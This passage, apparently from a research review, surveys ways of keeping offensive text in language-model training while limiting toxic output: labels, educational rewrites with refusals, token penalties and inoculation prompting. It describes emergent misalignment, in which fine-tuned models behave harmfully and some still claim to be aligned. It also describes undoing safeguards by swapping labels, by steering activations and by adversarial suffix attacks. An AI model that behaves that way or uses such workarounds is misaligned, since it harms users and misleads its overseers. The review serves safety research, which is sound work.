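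Both the cleaned-up pages and the new pairs were formatted as assistant replies, so that format alone is not enough. A blog post pasted in as a reply rarely answers the question, and a model may not treat it as something the assistant would say. Another possible explanation is that language models write differently from people. Vetter and colleagues could not separate the two explanations, but direct answers to the same questions by human writers would help. Wang's team likewise found that ordinary human-written data made GPT-4o broadly misaligned only when the model also became slightly incoherent. The profane answers in the LessWrong experiment were machine-written replies to real requests, the kind of data that seems to change a model most easily.

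### Predictions for ordinary offensive text

If the persona explanation is right, the effect of offensive text depends on which speaker the model attributes it to. Pretraining on insults from a forum thread should make a model better at imitating and recognising the kind of people who post them, but should change the assistant only if later training links it to those people. The results of training on 4chan data fit this fairly well. The base models became more toxic, but ordinary supervised fine-tuning was enough to remove the difference.

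Offensive words in the assistant's own replies should have a stronger effect, and the character the model adopts should depend on what else the replies contain. Suppose a model gives 0.9% weight to a foul-mouthed but helpful character, 0.1% to a malicious one, and nearly all the rest to a polite helper who never swears. If the foul-mouthed helper is twice as likely as the malicious character to write each accurate, profane answer, ten such answers raise the odds in the helper's favour from 9:1 to 9,216:1 ($9 \times 2^{10} = 9{,}216$). Training on helpful but profane replies should therefore make the model rude but still helpful, with almost no malice.

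That is roughly what megasilverfist found, apart from the ten malicious answers. The screening may have missed some hostile training examples. Profanity and hostility may also share directions in the model's activations because people often combine them, in which case training on friendly swearing would also strengthen some hostility. Comparing the profane model's activations with those of a model trained on insecure code would help distinguish these explanations.

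Text about AI should matter more than text about people, because it describes the role the assistant plays. The success of the documents about well-behaved AI supports this. Tice's personality test results are harder to explain. The base model with the lowest scores for manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy was trained on documents about misbehaving AI, with other writing about AI removed. Post-training erased most of the differences in these scores. Llama's psychopathy score jumped after training on tweets and no Qwen model's did, which does not fit a general rule about personas either.

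A model may not adopt a whole character at once. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned. Others behaved harmfully but identified themselves as aligned AI systems, so a single "evil persona" cannot account for both results.

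None of these studies pretrained a model on ordinary abuse and then measured its general character after post-training. A direct test would train three models on the same web text, with a different set of posts added for each. The first model would get abusive posts by people, the second would get the same posts attributed to AI assistants, and the third would get civil posts. If the persona explanation is right, the second model's assistant should change the most.

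## Keeping offensive text but labelling, explaining or rewriting it

Whether a model adopts the tone of rude text seems to depend partly on how training presents that text. Developers can therefore label, explain or rewrite an offensive document instead of leaving it as it is or deleting it.

Several methods are meant to let a model learn the useful content of offensive text without learning to be offensive. For example, a local forum might contain the mildly rude sentence "Some idiot changed the timetable, so the last bus now leaves at nine." Deleting it from the training data removes a fact about the bus along with the insult, while leaving it in teaches the model the fact but also makes it slightly more likely to call people idiots.

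### Labels in front of the text

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, cut a corpus into pieces of 2,000 tokens, scored each with Perspective, and labelled many of the pieces that scored at least 0.5 or below 0.1. The label was either a number or a plain description, such as "This is a toxic post." With the numeric label, the bus sentence, treated as its own piece, would begin "toxicity: 0.5". They put the non-toxic label in front of every prompt to the finished model.

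An ordinary model learns to imitate the whole mixture of toxic and non-toxic text:

$$p(x) = p(\text{toxic})\,p(x \mid \text{toxic}) + p(\text{non-toxic})\,p(x \mid \text{non-toxic})$$

About 4% of the pieces in this corpus scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, so a model that imitated it perfectly would, without a prompt, produce toxic text about 4% of the time. Labels let a model learn toxic and non-toxic text separately. It still learns to predict insults, because they follow toxic labels in training, but they become improbable after a non-toxic label. A non-toxic label still cannot guarantee a polite continuation, because a prompt can make rude text more likely, for example by beginning with "Some idiot".

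In the largest model, with 8.3 billion parameters, labelling with the plain description cut the toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts from 0.35 to 0.11 when the prompt included the label, and to 0.30 when it did not. A model trained on filtered text, with the toxic pieces replaced by harmless ones, scored 0.28. Labelling therefore reduced toxicity more than filtering only when the prompt included the label.

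Labelling more of the harmless text also helped. In one of the smaller models, the toxicity probability with the label was 0.25 when about 4% of all pieces carried the non-toxic description, and 0.14 when 31% did. Exact scores such as 0.67 worked much worse than two fixed values, perhaps because each exact score appears too rarely for a model to learn what it means.

Average accuracy on five tests of general ability hardly changed, going from 64.9% to 65.3%. The team also tested whether the models could recognise offensive posts when given 32 examples in the prompt. On a scale where guessing gives 50, the 8.3-billion-parameter model scored 54.7 with ordinary training, 61.0 with filtering and 61.7 with labels. The model with ordinary training scored only slightly above guessing, so this test could hardly have detected a loss of recognition.

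Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" before each sentence, depending on its score from the classifier Detoxify. If the forum post continued "Check the website before you travel", that sentence would get the good marker and only the insult would get the bad one. This worked substantially better than labelling whole documents.

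In one study, researchers trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. When prompted only with the marker for good text, the labelled model produced 4,096 texts with an average toxicity of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for an ordinary model. The labelled model was also slightly better at predicting the last word of a passage and about as good on language-understanding tests after fine-tuning. Filtering also reduced toxicity, but it lowered accuracy on the last-word test. Adding labels only for roughly the last half or the last tenth of training worked much less well than using them throughout.

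The team also had another language model search for prompts that produced abusive answers. Over ten rounds, every model's answers kept getting more toxic, but those from the model trained on labelled text stayed far less toxic than the ordinary model's. Detoxify both assigned the labels and scored the results, so the measured improvement may be larger than the real one.

Labels can also be reversed. Prabhumoye and colleagues concede that their model will write toxic text if given the toxic label. A company can add the polite label on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the model can swap it. Li and colleagues tested labelling too, but got lower toxicity by steering a model trained on 4chan posts. Allen-Zhu and Li's proposal to label each document with its website applies the same principle to factual reliability.

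### Adding context and refusals

A label leaves the offensive wording intact. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instead used a language model to rewrite harmful web pages as educational ones. They rated pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and used the results to train models with 1.7 billion parameters.

Pages rated 1 to 3 became podcasts, classroom lectures and similar texts that explain why the material is sensitive. For example, a teacher might tell a class that the last bus now leaves at nine, and that the resident who reported this was unfair to call the planner an idiot. Pages rated 4 or 5 became conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request. The bus sentence is too mild for this treatment, but in a comparable conversation, a user could ask for a post insulting the planner and the assistant could offer to help with a complaint instead. The team also turned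 these conversations into articles about the ethics involved.

The new versions can lose information. One original page described a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and noted that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the paper's excerpt from the new version, a child asks a parent about a postcard "from a long time ago", and neither mentions the place, the year or the popularity of such souvenirs.

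Finally, the researchers inserted a warning marker at random into unsafe text, at about one in twenty positions. Their search method, SafeBeam, uses this marker when the model generates text. It keeps several possible continuations and, at each step, discards the half for which the model assigns the highest probability to the marker coming next.

They measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. It was 44% for an ordinary base model and 11% for the safety-pretrained one. After identical post-training that included refusals, all models were close to zero. The differences returned when the team trained the models further on harmless school arithmetic problems:

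| Pretraining text | Attack success after arithmetic training (%) |
|---|---|
| Unmodified web text | 38.8 |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8 |
| With educational versions of pages rated 1 to 3 | 33.6 |
| With refusals as well | 25.1 |
| With articles on ethics as well | 20.0 |
| With the warning marker and SafeBeam as well | 8.4 |

A version trained with the marker only during fine-tuning scored about 30%, so early exposure to the marker seems to matter. How much each kind of text contributed is less certain, because the team added them in only one order. The ethics articles might have had a larger or smaller effect if the refusals had not been added first.

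Attack success measures whether a model complies with harmful requests. A model that refuses to write malware could still insult someone, and Maini and colleagues report neither a standard toxicity score nor a test of whether their model recognises offensive text. They found that it performed comparably to the ordinary model on general tests. Their introduction mentions a modest increase in needless refusals, but they found no increase when they tested 300 harmless requests that sound harmful.

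Sam and colleagues used this material in experiments on timing that compared starting points of 0%, 20% and 60% of pretraining with safe text alone. The paper charts attack success without giving the rates, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences. After further training on arithmetic, starting at 20% gave the lowest attack success under ordinary sampling, and starting at 0% gave the lowest with SafeBeam. Timing also affected attacks that append an optimised string of characters to a request, but only when the models used SafeBeam, in which case starting after 20% or 60% gave the most protection.

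Introducing the rewritten pages early in training did not reduce general ability. The average score over seven tests was 37.2% when they were introduced at the start, 36.7% when introduced 20% of the way through, 35.6% at 60%, and 36.1% with safe text alone. The clearest difference was on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, where the model trained on rewritten pages from the start scored 12.7% and the model never trained on them scored 6.0%. This fits the idea that rewritten pages preserve facts that deletion would lose. But an earlier start also meant more rewritten material, so the effects of timing and amount are hard to separate.

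### Rewriting the toxic words

Adding an explanation can turn one sentence into a whole conversation. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead try to change only the offensive part of a text and keep its meaning. They instruct a language model to rewrite the text politely, and use a much smaller model, trained on hate speech, to help identify the words to avoid.

At each step, the method compares the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token. After "Some", the small model might give "idiot" a much higher probability than the larger model does. The method then lowers the score of "idiot", and the larger model might write "Some official changed the timetable, so the last bus now leaves at nine." The more the two models' probabilities differ, the more tokens the method suppresses and the more strongly it suppresses them.

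It produces several versions and keeps the one with the highest value of

$$0.5\,(1-t) + 0.5\,s$$

where $t$ is the version's toxicity according to Detoxify and $s$ its similarity in meaning to the original. Suppose the version with "official" has a toxicity of 0.02 and a similarity of 0.90, which gives 0.94. A bland sentence about buses with no toxicity and a similarity of 0.50 would get 0.75. The original, with a toxicity of 0.90 and a similarity of 1, would get 0.55.

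The team did not pretrain a model on a rewritten corpus. They rewrote a collection of hate speech and fine-tuned four existing models on the result. The toxicity probability on ToxiGen prompts fell sharply, at some cost in general ability:

| Model | Toxicity probability | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.54 → 0.18 | 31.8 → 30.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.59 → 0.16 | 40.9 → 38.6 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.79 → 0.16 | 34.1 → 32.8 |
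| Falcon 7B | 0.59 → 0.13 | 39.3 → 35.1 |

The paper's abstract gives 0.42 as the starting figure for GPT-2 XL, but that matches the score of two earlier detoxification methods, not that of the untreated model.

The fine-tuned models also wrote less varied text. The proportion of distinct word pairs in Llama 2's output fell from 0.41 to 0.21, and the perplexity of that output, measured with the original Llama 2, rose from 7.5 to 18.4. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the outputs may have become more cautious and formulaic.

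They did not fine-tune a control model on the same amount of ordinary polite text. This matters because Gehman and colleagues had already more than halved GPT-2's toxicity probability on harmless prompts by training it on non-toxic web pages. A version of the corpus rewritten with the instruction alone serves as a partial control. Training GPT-2 XL on that version lowered the toxicity probability only to 0.48, while training it on the version whose rewriting also used the comparison with the small model lowered it to 0.26, so the stronger rewriting had an effect of its own.

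It is less clear that the rewriting removed the hostility. Much hate speech is offensive because of what it claims about a group, and a rewrite that preserves the meaning could repeat that claim in politer words. Detoxify helped choose the rewrites and then scored the models, so it might have missed politely worded contempt at both stages. Human ratings of the models' output would help settle this.

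### Penalising particular tokens

Training can also leave an offensive sentence unchanged but discourage the model from predicting the insult in it. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) uses influence functions to select the tokens to discourage. These functions estimate, without retraining the model, how its behaviour would change if one piece of training text counted slightly more.

For each training token, the team estimated the effect on the probability of toxic continuations and subtracted the effect on harmless ones. The subtraction matters because common words such as "the" make both kinds of text easier to predict. They then selected tokens with very high scores, together with their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the corpus. If $T$ is the set of selected tokens, training minimises

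$$-\sum_{j \notin T} \log p(x_j \mid x_{<j}) + \lambda \sum_{j \in T} \log p(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

with $\lambda = 1$. The first sum is the usual training loss. The second has the opposite sign, so training lowers the probability of the selected tokens. In the bus sentence, the model would learn to predict "timetable" and "nine" as usual, but to avoid "idiot" after "Some". It would still read "idiot" as context for the words that follow.

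Removing the half of the corpus with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by only a third and made the model clearly worse at predicting text. The penalty was much more effective, lowering the toxicity probability from 0.59 to 0.07 in a billion-parameter model trained on a billion tokens of OpenWebText. A word list lowered it to 0.45, a toxicity filter to 0.36 and DPO to 0.43.

The penalty also reduced general performance more than filtering did. Accuracy at predicting a passage's last word fell from 50.9% to 46.4%, compared with 49.1% under the toxicity filter. One possible reason is that the penalty also covers harmless neighbouring words, such as "changed" in the bus sentence. The team suggests that the small training corpus was the cause. When they instead applied the penalty while further training existing models, toxicity fell by a similar factor and general performance hardly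 changed.

Korbak and colleagues had tried a related penalty on every token of a toxic sentence. The resulting model resisted hostile prompts better than those trained with their other methods, but was much less accurate on the same last-word test. Penalizing only a few selected tokens seems to avoid much of that loss in accuracy.

IF-GUIDE used Detoxify both to choose its examples of toxic text and to score the results. On a different classifier, trained to detect implied hostility, the same billion-parameter model's toxicity probability fell from 0.56 to 0.23. This is a 2.4-fold reduction, compared with 9-fold on Detoxify, but still larger than the filters achieved. The difference is consistent with the penalty removing obvious insults more thoroughly than polite contempt.

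Coalson and colleagues' model could evidently still write toxic text, which the penalty had taught it to suppress. They identified the direction in the model's activations that separates toxic from non-toxic prompts, and pushing the activations the opposite way along it raised the toxicity probability to 1. This suggests that their models do not avoid toxic concepts altogether, as they argue from the fact that the internal layers never gave toxic words much probability.

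### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting changes the request instead of the offensive reply. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add to each training example an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when they use the model. If the training reply is the bus sentence, the request might be to write a very mean and disrespectful response. The request then accounts for the insult, so training pushes the model less towards being rude in general. Similarly, training on insecure code did not make models malicious when the user in the examples had asked for it.

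The researchers sketch the mechanism with a simple formula. The change in an unwanted trait during ordinary use is roughly

$$k\,(T^* - T_s)$$

where $T^*$ is the level of the trait in the training replies, $T_s$ is the level that the untrained model already shows when it receives the instruction, and $k$ measures how far the training carries over to requests without it. Suppose the replies have a harassment score of 0.36, and the untrained model scores 0.05 normally and 0.30 when told to be mean. With $k=1$, ordinary training would raise its normal score by 0.31, and training with the instruction would raise it by only 0.06.

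To test this on offensive text, the team trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 24,000 replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's opinions. They chose replies that were persuasive and toxic, with an average harassment score of 0.362 on OpenAI's moderation classifier. Four of five instructions lowered the trained model's harassment score compared with a baseline that added a safety instruction only when the model was used. Blunt instructions worked better than mild ones. A request for a response that would "trigger a moderation API" did not work, perhaps because it describes the rudeness only indirectly.

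The successful instructions also slightly raised the replies' persuasiveness as rated by Claude Sonnet, though Wichers and colleagues suspect that Claude Sonnet gives politer arguments higher ratings. The trained model was no more abusive than the comparison model when explicitly told to be mean. But using the method on harmless Reddit replies made the model worse at following instructions, presumably because the request to be mean no longer matched the reply. Early tests also suggest that the protection weakens with longer training.

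### Comparing the methods

The table gives the main result for each method. "TP" is toxicity probability.

| Method | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain descriptions, 8.3 billion parameters (Prabhumoye and colleagues) | TP 0.35 → 0.11 with the label, 0.30 without | 54.7 → 61.7, where guessing gives 50 | Unchanged |
| Good and bad markers, 124 million (Korbak and colleagues) | Average score 0.0141 → 0.0011 | Not measured | About the same |
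| Context, refusals and warning marker, 1.7 billion (Maini and colleagues) | Not measured; attack success 38.8% → 8.4% | Not measured | About the same |
| Rewriting, Llama 2 7B (Shao and colleagues) | TP 0.59 → 0.16 | Not measured | MMLU down 2.3 points; less varied text |
| Token penalty, 1 billion (Coalson and colleagues) | TP 0.59 → 0.07 | Not measured | Last-word accuracy down 4.5 points |
| Inoculation, 7 billion (Wichers and colleagues) | Lower harassment score | Not measured | Worse instruction following after harmless data |

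The rows cannot be ranked against each other because the teams used different models, prompts and classifiers. Comparisons within each study are more reliable. Labelling and the token penalty each reduced toxic output more than filtering did in the same experiment, but only labelling did so without a clear loss of general ability. Nobody appears to have compared all these methods on one model and corpus.

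These methods also differ in what they require after training. The polite label has to be in the prompt, and SafeBeam requires control over how each word is selected. Rewriting, the token penalty and inoculation require neither, so they suit a model that other people will download and run themselves.

The largest gap in the evidence is whether these methods preserve a model's ability to recognise offensive text, which Longpre and colleagues found that strict filtering reduces. Labelling should preserve it best, because the model still has to predict insults after a toxic label. A token penalty could weaken it by training the model not to predict insults, although a model may still recognise a word it has learned not to write. For educational rewriting, the nearest evidence comes from Sam and colleagues, who found that safe and unsafe text were more clearly separated in the activations of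 their early-start models. This shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model would use it to moderate a forum. Maini and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could test them on ToxiGen without pretraining new ones.
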